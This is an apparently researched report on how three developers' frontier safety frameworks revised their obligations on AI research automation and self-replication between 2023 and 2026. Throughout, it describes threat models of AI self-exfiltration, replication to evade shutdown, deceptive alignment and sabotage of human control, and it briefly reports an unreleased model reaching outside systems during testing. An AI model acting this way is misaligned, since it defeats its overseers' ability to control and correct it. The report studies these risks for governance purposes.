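# How obligations on AI research automation were revised in frontier safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

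## The three frameworks and what an obligation in them consists of

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out in advance what it will do if one of them becomes dangerous. The company names a level of capability, commits to testing for it, and lists the protections it will have in place when a model reaches it. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). All three cover weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research automation, which means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers.

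METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation, introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with such policies. The policies were voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also helped the company meet its 2023 commitments to the White House and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which were voluntary too. Developers have since become subject to legal duties as well. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its practices, including those that go beyond legal requirements.

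### Why AI research automation is in the frameworks

The frameworks cover research automation because developers worry about how fast it could advance AI. A model that writes good training code does not directly injure anyone, unlike one that helps someone make a biological weapon. When Anthropic added a research threshold in 2024, it argued that models able to automate research could bring rapid and unpredictable advances, faster than the company could evaluate and address the new risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains much the same argument and adds a risk to human control of the AI system itself. Anthropic wanted to finish a full round of tests, and the decision based on it, within about a month. OpenAI's example of extreme acceleration is a generation of model improvement in four weeks, so at that pace the next generation would arrive at about the time the tests on the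 last one ended.

The other concern is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. If the model can do AI research, the thief gets more than one dangerous skill, because the model can help build its successors. Google DeepMind (2025) therefore recommended particularly high security levels for this domain in the second version of its framework.

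OpenAI closely tracks a category of capability only if the associated risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It justified including AI research by calling the risk plausible, new and potentially irremediable, but described the harm only as "hard-to-predict". If the harm comes indirectly, through whatever faster research might lead to, there is no obvious amount of automation at which protections should begin. Anthropic alone has added, split, clarified or revised its research threshold in four versions of its policy.

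### One obligation taken apart

The obligation that Anthropic attached to its AI R&D-4 threshold in RSP 2.2, effective from May 2025, is a good example because it has every part such an obligation can have. Two of Anthropic's terms need defining first.

An AI Safety Level (ASL) standard is a numbered set of safeguards. Each standard includes security measures to prevent theft of the weights and deployment measures to prevent dangerous use by customers or staff. ASL-2 is the baseline, and its security should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 security should stop most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, and ASL-4 security should stop states. Before October 2024, Anthropic used ASL labels for models as well as safeguards, so "ASL-3" in the first RSP can mean either.

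Effective compute is a measure of training scale that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. If a new model performs as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have with *K* times the training computation, its effective compute is *K* times the old model's. For example, if a developer doubles the computation it uses and also finds a method that gets the same result from half as much, effective compute rises fourfold.

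| Part | What Anthropic undertook at AI R&D-4 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. |
| Test | Anthropic must show that a notably more capable model is unlikely to reach the trigger; if it cannot, it acts as though the model has. |
| Security | The weights must have the protection of the ASL-3 Security Standard. |
| Affirmative case | Anthropic must argue in writing that it has reduced the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level. |
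| Consequence of failure | Anthropic adopts equally strong interim measures or, failing that, withdraws the model or deletes its weights; it trains nothing as capable until ASL-3 security is in place. |
| Exception | Anthropic might lower the safeguards if another developer passes the threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones and so creates a serious risk for the world. |

Under this test, Anthropic must make the case that a "notably more capable" model falls short of the threshold. A model counts as notably more capable after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic conceded that there might be a long period in which no model was demonstrably near a threshold but the company could not rule out that one had reached it. The wording requires the safeguards even in that case.

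Anthropic tied the pause in training to ASL-3 security, and a footnote lets training continue once that security is in place, even if the deployment safeguards are not ready. No similar sentence requires a pause if the affirmative case fails. A company with well-guarded weights and a poor argument about misalignment would therefore have broken its promise, but the clause on pausing would not clearly have stopped it from training.

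Anthropic placed the exception in a footnote to the paragraph on who may change the policy. If it used the exception, the company would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate.

A developer can change any of these parts without changing the others. Raising the trigger postpones the security duty, perhaps by years, even if the text on security stays the same.

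OpenAI's obligations divide along similar lines, but at two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI defines High capabilities as those that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Critical capabilities bring a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. As a general rule, a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development, while a Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The entry for AI self-improvement, OpenAI's name for research automation, departs from this rule. At High, it lists only security controls. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

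Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines them as levels at which a model may, without mitigation, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to such harm and then the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. Machine learning R&D, the company's term for AI research, has its own CCLs.

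Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 security "is required" at AI R&D-4. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it was recommending security levels as the minimum it thought the whole frontier AI field should apply. A recommendation to an industry binds the company making it less tightly than a requirement would, even when the recommended level is higher.

The usual scale for comparing security levels across companies comes from RAND, an American research institute. It has five security levels (SL), each describing the class of attacker a developer protects its model weights against, from amateurs at SL1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. Anthropic cites the RAND report among its guidance for ASL-3 but defines that standard with its own list of attackers.

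### The versions

Anthropic gives a dated list of versions, as does Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI has issued two versions of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2023) presented the first, the Beta, as a "living document". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the second, which was the first change since the launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

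| Date | Version | Main point for AI research automation, or main change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | RSP 1.0 | Threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation; none for AI research as such |
| 18 December 2023 | Preparedness Framework Beta | AI research falls under "Model Autonomy" |
| 17 May 2024 | FSF 1.0 | Machine learning R&D is a domain of its own |
| 15 October 2024 | RSP 2.0 | First AI R&D threshold |
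| 4 February 2025 | FSF 2.0 | A recommended security level for each CCL |
| 31 March 2025 | RSP 2.1 | Two research thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 |
| 15 April 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2 | AI self-improvement is a category of its own |
| 14 May 2025 | RSP 2.2 | Fewer kinds of insider within ASL-3 security |
| 22 September 2025 | FSF 3.0 | Sharper CCL definitions; fuller account of risk assessment |
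| 24 February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | Complete rewrite, including the duty to pause |
| 2 April 2026 | RSP 3.1 | Clearer definition of the research threshold |
| 17 April 2026 | FSF 3.1 | Tracked Capability Levels; machine learning R&D joined with misalignment |
| 29 April 2026 | RSP 3.2 | New powers over external review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's board |
| 26 May 2026 | RSP 3.3 | Revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons |
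| 8 July 2026 | RSP 3.4 | Revised threshold for automated research |

A date in the table does not always mark when a duty took effect. Google DeepMind (2024) called its first version, FSF 1.0, exploratory and aimed to have it fully implemented by early 2025. The second version came out on 4 February 2025, so for most of the time FSF 1.0 was current, it described duties that the company was still preparing to carry out.

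The latest version on Anthropic's list was still RSP 3.4 in mid-November 2026, and the latest on Google DeepMind's was FSF 3.1 in late July. In September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that Google had introduced a higher security level and new tracked tiers below its red lines. frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* shows that both features belong to version 3.1, so the report is not evidence of a later version.

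OpenAI's position is less settled. In August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal cyber testing, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as a rewrite of "the whole thing", which is a stronger claim than any in OpenAI's post.

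On 1 September OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first at that level in any category. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework it was applying. Yet OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for structured arguments about the risk of a training run and mentioned work on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, describes protections from research through to public release. No third version of the Preparedness Framework was known by then.

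### Four verdicts on a change

This report uses four words to describe how a revision changed an obligation. "Added" means that the new version contains an obligation the old one lacked, such as the first AI R&D threshold in RSP 2.0. If a revision makes an existing obligation more demanding, the extra requirements also count as added.

"Loosened" means that the obligation remains but requires less. In RSP 2.0, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

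A duty "made conditional" applies only if some further fact is true, usually a fact about the world outside the model. OpenAI's safeguards at High and Critical are conditional because the company may adjust them if another developer releases an equally capable system without comparable safeguards.

"Dropped" means that the developer withdrew the obligation, with or without a replacement. For example, Anthropic had committed to defining the evaluations for each ASL by the time it developed models at the level below. In RSP 2.1 it withdrew this commitment, which it considered needlessly complex, and instead committed to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

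A single revision can weaken a framework in one respect and strengthen it in another. RSP 2.0 turned Anthropic's old threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation into a "checkpoint". Reaching it now calls for more testing and faster preparation but no longer automatically triggers stronger safeguards.

A change of wording does not always change an obligation. OpenAI deleted the levels "low" and "medium" from version 2 on the ground that they had played no operational part in its work. If so, the deletion removed nothing that the company had to do. A change to an obligation is easier to miss when it is made elsewhere in the document. Anthropic called RSP 2.2 a minor revision, and it amended one footnote. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people against whom ASL-3 security must protect. The new one excludes sophisticated insiders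 in general, defined as people who have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Because AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security, the amendment loosened Anthropic's obligation on research automation without changing the passage on research.

The developers' own summaries of their changes are therefore only a starting point. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, told readers not to rely on the change log appended to OpenAI's second version because it was incomplete. Even a frank summary can leave room for argument. Anthropic wrote that RSP 3.1 did not significantly change the policy's substance and only clarified that a doubled rate of progress meant progress in AI capabilities overall, not researchers' productivity. For anyone who had read the earlier text as referring to productivity, the threshold had changed, and probably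 risen, since doubling researchers' productivity may not double progress if they still have to wait for the same computers.

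## How AI research was separated from general autonomy

Anthropic's frameworks closely fit a common account in which developers began with a broad worry about autonomous AI and later narrowed it to AI research. OpenAI's fit it partly, since AI research was in its autonomy category from the beginning. Google DeepMind's fit it least, because the company started with separate domains for autonomy and research and then dropped autonomy.

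Autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and keep running without human help, lost its place in all three frameworks. A model with this ability might earn money online, rent servers and run more copies of itself on them. A model that automates AI research might instead find a better training method or help build its own successor. Both kinds of work involve long stretches of unsupervised programming, so a test for one capability gives some evidence about the other. But a model could have either capability without the other, so a threshold for research may miss a model that can replicate.

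### Anthropic: from trigger to checkpoint

In RSP 1.0, Anthropic named two general sources of catastrophic risk. One was misuse. The other was autonomy and replication, in which models might become able to spread and, because methods for steering them are imperfect, act against the intentions of their designers or users. Each source had its own test for whether a model was ASL-3.

Anthropic called the test for replication "autonomous replication in the lab". A model met it by showing early signs of being able to copy itself, which Anthropic defined as a 50% aggregate success rate on tasks in an appendix. A model also met it if fine-tuning, better prompts or added tools could bring it to that rate for less than 1% of its training cost. Anthropic consulted the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, now called METR, when developing the tests.

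Once a model met the test, all ASL-3 duties applied. Anthropic had to keep non-state attackers from stealing the weights and make theft expensive even for states. It also had to compartmentalize knowledge of its training techniques. Before deployment it needed controls on internal use, automated detection of misuse, and intensive red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. If Anthropic became able to build such a model before it could comply with these rules, it would pause scaling or delay deployment.

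This was a low threshold for such demanding obligations. The tasks measured what a model could do if nobody tried to stop it, and Anthropic acknowledged that this condition limited the risk significantly. The first policy also covered only damage that an AI model causes directly. Anthropic considered AI's indirect role in broader social processes important but left it out. Much of the worry about automated research concerns indirect harm, which may help explain why Anthropic began with replication.

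Readers disagreed about what the 50% meant. One passage referred to a list of tasks, while the appendix described a type of task that would take an expert two to eight hours. After Anthropic reported on its evaluations in May 2024, critics objected that it had treated a 50% result as an early warning, although the policy made it part of the definition of ASL-3, and they wanted a formal amendment. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had replaced the placeholder tasks and that one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first, but it considered the new tests a stronger assessment.

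Anthropic separated AI research from general autonomy in RSP 2.0, in October 2024. It kept the two-to-eight-hour tasks as a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can perform a wide range of advanced software engineering tasks of that length by itself. Once a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test for the new AI R&D threshold and share an update on its progress. It would also "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 Security Standard by that point. The checkpoint did not require any deployment safeguards.

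In the changelog, Anthropic said it had adopted the replication trigger to have some threshold while it came to understand the threats better. It now believed that replication capabilities, at the levels it had first considered, would not require ASL-3 safeguards. It added the research threshold because automated research might outpace its evaluations, and because the threshold might give early warning of models able to automate research and development in other fields.

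The explanation for demoting replication is believable, given how much Anthropic had hedged the trigger in 2023, but it is incomplete. If the old threshold was too low to justify ASL-3, Anthropic could have set a higher one, such as a model that can pay for its own servers and evade attempts to shut it down. The appendix to RSP 2.0 describes almost exactly this danger, with models that earn revenue and use it to run copies of themselves in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations", but Anthropic attached no threshold to it.

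Anthropic left open the possibility of making autonomous replication a threshold again. It named replication, in a parenthesis, as a capability that might deserve attention similar to AI research, and it committed to updating its list of thresholds for additional risks when a model reached the checkpoint. RSP 2.2 kept the parenthesis but omitted that update from the steps Anthropic would take at the checkpoint, leaving only a commitment to begin testing for the research threshold "and any additional risks". Anthropic could still restore the replication threshold under its general commitment, made in RSP 2.1, to reconsider all thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

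A threshold for models that act against their developer appeared in a different form in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance, describes a threshold for "high-stakes sabotage" alongside one for automated research. When a model reaches the sabotage threshold, Anthropic commits to describing the model's capabilities and its own monitoring practices. In 2023, by contrast, early signs of replication required the company to protect the model before training it further.

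### OpenAI: one category divided into three

OpenAI's framework covered AI research from the start. The Beta grouped AI R&D with autonomous replication and adaptation in a category called Model Autonomy. It described autonomy as a prerequisite for a model to improve itself, acquire resources or exfiltrate itself (copy its own weights out of the company's systems). The category had four levels, and "Low" covered a model that could take only single actions on explicit instruction. The other three levels look quite different if one considers independent survival separately from technical work.

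| Level in the Beta | Acting and surviving independently | Programming and AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, such as a rented cloud server | Carries out well-specified coding tasks on a small or artificial codebase |
| High | No entry | Carries out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on production code that bring self-improvement significantly closer |
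| Critical | Survives and replicates in the wild with minimal instruction, or exfiltrates itself past current security | Conducts AI research fully autonomously |

A model could reach Medium or Critical by meeting the criterion in either column, but High had only a research criterion, so a model could not become High in "autonomy" by being good at acquiring resources. Much of the category was therefore already about AI research in 2023, despite its name. OpenAI also gave a separate reason for each Critical criterion. It expected a replicating or self-exfiltrating model to be very difficult to control, and it thought that a fully autonomous researcher could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better ones.

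OpenAI grouped research and replication for practical reasons, not because it thought these very different dangers were one risk. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, it cited operational efficiency and a wish to keep the list of categories fairly short.

By version 2, OpenAI had five criteria for making a capability a "Tracked Category", for which it measures every covered model and prepares safeguards. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irremediable. A risk is plausible if there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm, and measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm. It is new if nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of a baseline for comparison.

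OpenAI credited Meta's framework with informing these criteria. A capability that does not meet them but could still contribute to severe harm may become a "Research Category". OpenAI then works on the threat model and better measurements, and shares summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, periodically reviews the results and considers whether to recommend changes. Research Categories have no threshold, and OpenAI listed their follow-up measures in a column titled "Potential response".

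When OpenAI applied the criteria to Model Autonomy, it split the category into three. AI Self-improvement became a Tracked Category. Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, became a Research Category, as did Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. The same revision moved nuclear and radiological capabilities down to the Research Categories, partly because OpenAI could not fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. The revision also removed persuasion from the framework.

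OpenAI said it separated self-improvement because a hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities was a distinct risk, and because it already measured self-improvement with different evaluations from those it used for the other two parts, long-range autonomy and replication. It wrote that the threat models for those two were not yet mature enough for a Tracked Category but might be in future.

The argument about evaluations is the stronger of the two. A company can give a model real engineering problems from its own codebase and compare the results with its staff's work. It is much harder to test safely whether a model could keep itself running outside the company's control. The argument about threat models is less convincing because OpenAI had already sketched a path from replication to danger in the Beta, in which a model spreads, adapts to attempts to shut it down and plans across many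 domains. Version 2 did not explain what this account lacked. OpenAI also described the harm it expected from self-improvement as "hard-to-predict", so it seems to have accepted a fairly open-ended scenario for research while asking for a more settled one for replication.

### Google DeepMind: autonomy removed, research moved twice

Google DeepMind separated AI research from general autonomy from the beginning. FSF 1.0 had four domains: Autonomy, Biosecurity, Cybersecurity, and Machine Learning R&D. The company chose them because its early research suggested that future models were most likely to pose risks there. A model reached the single CCL for Autonomy if it could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Machine Learning R&D had two CCLs.

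Google DeepMind treated both autonomy and AI research as misuse risks. It worried that bad actors might direct or support a self-sustaining model, and that a mismanaged model capable of AI research might let them develop advanced AI themselves. It deferred the risk of a model acting against people on its own to future work, under the heading "Misaligned AI".

Google DeepMind (2025) took up that work in a section of FSF 2.0 on "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control. It also removed Autonomy from the domains, without giving a reason in the body of the document. The deceptive alignment CCLs measure different abilities from the Autonomy CCL, so they do not replace it. They concern stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment). A model that could rent servers and copy itself, but could not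 get past basic oversight, would have reached the Autonomy CCL but not these.

Google DeepMind kept Machine Learning R&D under misuse in FSF 2.0, but noted that research capabilities might worsen risks in other domains over the longer term. It listed a "broader approach" to these capabilities as future work, since security and deployment safeguards might not be enough for safety measures and social institutions to keep up with faster AI development.

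In FSF 3.0, Google DeepMind moved Machine Learning R&D out of the misuse category and into its own section. It said such capabilities could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks and so act as a "cross-cutting risk factor" for other routes to severe harm. According to the company, the capabilities might indicate that a model is better able to undermine human control, and might give developers an incentive to deploy models more widely, and therefore at greater risk. It also said outsiders might still misuse them to obtain powerful AI.

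The reclassification made internal deployment a concern as well as release. A developer concerned only with misuse by customers can concentrate on the models it releases, but a model can also cause harm while working on AI research inside the company. Google DeepMind explained in a footnote that its deployment safeguards for AI research differed from those for misuse because the deployments that could lead to severe harm were different, and it extended the research safeguards to large-scale internal use.

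Google DeepMind also gave misalignment a separate section in FSF 3.0, but called it "illustrative only" and attached no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. In FSF 3.1, it combined Machine Learning R&D and misalignment in one section, explaining this as a tiered approach. The lower tier is a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness, above which misalignment risks may begin to arise. The higher tier consists of the research CCLs, where risks from misalignment, misuse and wider structural changes may become severe.

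The lower tier's definition repeats the first illustrative level from version 3.0 almost word for word, but Google DeepMind now says it will periodically assess the misalignment risk from any model that reaches this tier. It will also add safeguards if the remaining risk from internal deployment is unacceptable. These commitments tie AI research more closely to the question of whether people can control a model, two years after the company began by treating research and autonomy as separate forms of misuse.

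### The duties on replication that disappeared

The new categories made the frameworks more precise about AI research. In adopting them, each developer also removed or weakened its commitments on models that could replicate themselves.

| Developer | Earlier consequence of replication | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSP 1.0: ASL-3 security and deployment measures, with a pause or delay if Anthropic could not comply | RSP 2.0: more testing, and ASL-3 security as an aim |
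| OpenAI | Beta: no further development, except to improve safety, until safeguards brought the risk down from Critical | Version 2: further research and a possible return to the tracked list |
| Google DeepMind | FSF 1.0: if safeguards were not ready in time, a hold on deployment or development, or additional protocols | FSF 2.0: no replication threshold |

For replication, Anthropic loosened its security obligation and dropped its deployment obligation, OpenAI dropped its limit on development, and Google DeepMind dropped its threshold. These changes weakened the written policies, but their practical effects varied.

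Anthropic dropped the most fully specified obligation. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a blog post criticizing version 2.0, the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons now triggered ASL-3 deployment and security measures, while the AI research threshold triggered only the security measures. The post objected that, apart from a parenthetical mention of replication, the policy did not address self-exfiltration, scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) or keeping control of models. It also complained that the policy's focus had shifted from containment to security.

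The point about containment is fair. RSP 1.0 included the possibility that a model "autonomously escapes during internal use" among the risks of merely possessing it, while RSP 2.0 defined its security standards as protection against malicious actors. The rest of the objection goes a little too far, because Anthropic did expect to require a strong written case about models pursuing misaligned goals. However, it tied that expectation to the research threshold, so a model that could replicate but couldn't do a junior researcher's job would not have required one. Anthropic's closest reply is the claim in its changelog that the old capability level did not justify ASL-3.

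OpenAI kept part of its old concern about autonomy elsewhere in version 2. One possible response it lists to long-range autonomy is a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in a Tracked Category. Under cybersecurity, OpenAI also recognizes that a model able to act alone for long periods and evade sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. A model that escapes by hacking may therefore still meet a threshold. OpenAI defines replication, a Research Category, to exclude anything that relies on tracked capabilities, so no threshold covers a model that spreads by more ordinary means, such as earning money, renting servers and deceiving people.

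Google DeepMind probably gave up the least in practice. In FSF 1.0, it had not yet decided which level of security or deployment safeguards should apply to any CCL, including the one for Autonomy. The company was still preparing to implement that version for most of the time it was current, so it may have removed the replication threshold before the threshold ever applied to a model.

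## How much research automation each threshold requires

While the three developers cut back their thresholds for replication, they kept the ones for AI research and rewrote them several times. Some of these research thresholds compare the model with a worker, such as a junior researcher. Others set a speed, such as doubling the rate of AI progress. A developer can compare a model with a worker before using it, but a model might greatly speed up research without fully replacing anyone. A speed threshold covers that case, although the developer may have evidence of the speedup only once the model is already doing research.

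The table lists the thresholds up to September 2025 in order of publication. The last column gives each revision's effect on how capable a model has to be before the developer's duties begin.

| Version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Effect on height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework Beta, December 2023 | Performs open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on production code | Does AI research fully autonomously | First version |
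| FSF 1.0, May 2024 | Could speed up research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Could automate all AI R&D at a fraction of human labour costs | First version |
| RSP 2.0, October 2024 | Fully automates an entry-level researcher's work, or doubles the rate of progress | None; the two conditions form one threshold | First version |
| FSF 2.0, February 2025 | Substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Can automate all AI R&D at a competitive cost | Lower: unclear. Higher: lowered |
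| RSP 2.1, March 2025 | Fully automates an entry-level researcher's work | Doubles the rate of progress | Clarified |
| Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Has the impact of a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast | Lower: probably raised. Higher: raised |
| FSF 3.0, September 2025 | Has already sped up AI progress substantially | Can automate any Google team working on AI capabilities, at comparable cost | Lower: raised. Higher: mostly clarified |

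### Anthropic: a junior researcher or a doubled pace

Anthropic's RSP 2.0 set one threshold that a model could reach in either of two ways. It could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, "as assessed by performance on representative tasks", or it could cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where that rate is the yearly growth of effective compute.

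Anthropic put a number on the acceleration. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 three things had multiplied together each year:

- Developers used 4.2 times as much computation to train frontier models.
- Better algorithms had the same effect as a further 2.8 times.
- Post-training enhancements, such as better prompts and tools, had the effect of another 3 times.

Multiplying 4.2 × 2.8 × 3 gives about 35, so effective compute grew about 35-fold in an average year. Over two average years, that compounds to 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold growth, which Anthropic rounded to about 1000. The company would treat the acceleration as dramatic if it observed or projected that much growth within a single year in the world's most capable model. Because a projection is enough, Anthropic need not wait out the year before acting.

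The figure of 1000 is uncertain. Anthropic took its numbers for computation and algorithms from research by Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, but it called the number for post-training enhancements an informal estimate. If that number were 2, the same method would give a threshold of about 550-fold growth, and if it were 4, about 2,200-fold (author's arithmetic). The definition also has no method for separating a model's contribution from everything else that makes AI progress faster. For example, effective compute would grow faster if a competitor bought far more chips, but presumably Anthropic would not then conclude that its own model had the "ability to cause" the acceleration.

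In RSP 2.1, Anthropic split the two conditions into separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 for the entry-level researcher and AI R&D-5 for the acceleration, so that it could attach different safeguards to each. The change was a clarification, since any model that would have reached the old threshold would still reach at least one of the new ones.

By RSP 2.2, Anthropic had also removed the phrase about representative tasks. The company could now rely more freely on other evidence, such as its experience of using a model, but readers lost the only indication of how it would decide whether a model could "fully automate" an entry-level researcher's job. The threshold may also rise over time, because the company can expect more of new recruits if researchers hand their routine coding to AI models.

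RSP 3.0, in February 2026, described the acceleration as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". With RSP 3.1, Anthropic ruled out reading this as a doubling of researchers' productivity. Its note on that version refers to "the AI R&D capability threshold" in the singular and gives the doubled rate of progress as the example. If duties on automated research now begin at the doubling, RSP 3.0 raised the starting point a long way, because a model could do an entry-level researcher's whole job without coming close to doubling the rate of AI progress.

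Anthropic revised the threshold again in RSP 3.4, in July 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". It had given the same reason in May for revising its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The phrase does not show whether Anthropic raised or lowered the research threshold, since a threshold that fits a threat badly may be too high or too low.

### OpenAI: from one task to the whole company's research

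OpenAI's High threshold originally concerned a single kind of task. OpenAI's example was a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) that trains a new model on highly diverse data to make it better at editing codebases. The model being assessed would have to use the company's internal tools and documentation. OpenAI expected a model that could do this to speed up research immediately. But it did not think this level showed an ability to sustain improvements, so the gains might be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

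Version 2 instead measures a model's effect on the whole company. A model is High if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI regards this as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By the time a model reaches High, OpenAI must have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical.

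The change probably raised the threshold. Under the Beta, a model might have qualified by completing one sufficiently important piece of open-ended work, whereas under version 2 it has to make a difference across the entire research staff. A possible exception is a model that does only routine engineering, but does it very quickly and for everyone. It might have the impact of a good assistant without doing anything novel, and it would then be High under version 2 but not under the Beta.

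The 2024 baseline makes OpenAI's threshold firmer because OpenAI cannot reset the comparison every year, as Anthropic in effect could if it came to expect more of entry-level staff. Researchers who already use AI tools might notice only a small improvement with each new model, but those improvements add up when measured from 2024.

OpenAI raised its Critical threshold more clearly. In the Beta, a model reached this level if it could conduct AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a twofold improvement in compute efficiency, which halves the computation needed for a given result. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as Anthropic estimates, a twofold gain equals about eight months of ordinary algorithmic progress (author's arithmetic). The Beta set no time limit for finding such an improvement.

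Version 2 still describes Critical as "fully automated AI R&D" but defines it by two indicators, either of which is enough. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". A model that did research unaided, but no better or faster than a competent person, could therefore have been Critical under the Beta without meeting either indicator in version 2.

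OpenAI had warned in the Beta that its thresholds were speculative and that it would keep refining them. Its note on the changed categories in version 2 did not explain why it had made the definitions more demanding. A likely reason is that Critical now generally means a kind of threat with no ready precedent. Adding an autonomous researcher of ordinary ability is much like hiring another employee, but no company has had its whole research programme run five times as fast.

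### Google DeepMind: from what a model could do to what it has done

In version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the lower of the two critical capability levels for AI research if its wide deployment at a leading lab could significantly accelerate AI research, "e.g. improving the pace of algorithmic progress by 3X". A model also reached this level if it could speed up other research groups to a comparable degree.

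In FSF 2.0, Google DeepMind changed its example from a tripling of algorithmic progress to overall AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 rate. The calculation below shows that this change could have raised or lowered the threshold, because better algorithms are only one source of AI progress, and tripling one source may do less than doubling the total.

FSF 3.0 gives no number. Its threshold is now progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but it doesn't define "substantially" or the historical period. A smaller change in wording has a larger effect, because FSF 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to bring about the acceleration, while FSF 3.0 covers only one that "has been used" to do so. Read literally, this means a newly trained model cannot be at this CCL, whatever its capabilities, until people have used it and progress has accelerated as a result. The revision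 therefore raised the threshold, or at least delayed when a model reaches it.

The company explained its changes to the CCLs only in general terms. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had sharpened the definitions to identify the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. This is consistent with deliberately raising the thresholds, since FSF 2.0 had described its CCLs as conservative. However, the revision deleted the only figure in the definition, so "sharpened" describes it poorly.

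Another passage in FSF 3.0 better supports the wording "has been used". Google DeepMind does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into machine learning R&D than it does, so it may treat its own rate of progress as evidence of what a model can do. An outsider might spot a way to build a weapon with a model when the company's testers had not, but is much less likely to be better than Google at using the model to improve AI. The argument is sound for a model the company already uses heavily. It is weaker for a new model, or when the company limits its own use of a model that thieves would use without restraint.

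The company also expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". If three models and new internal tools together speed up research, it is unclear which of the models has reached the CCL.

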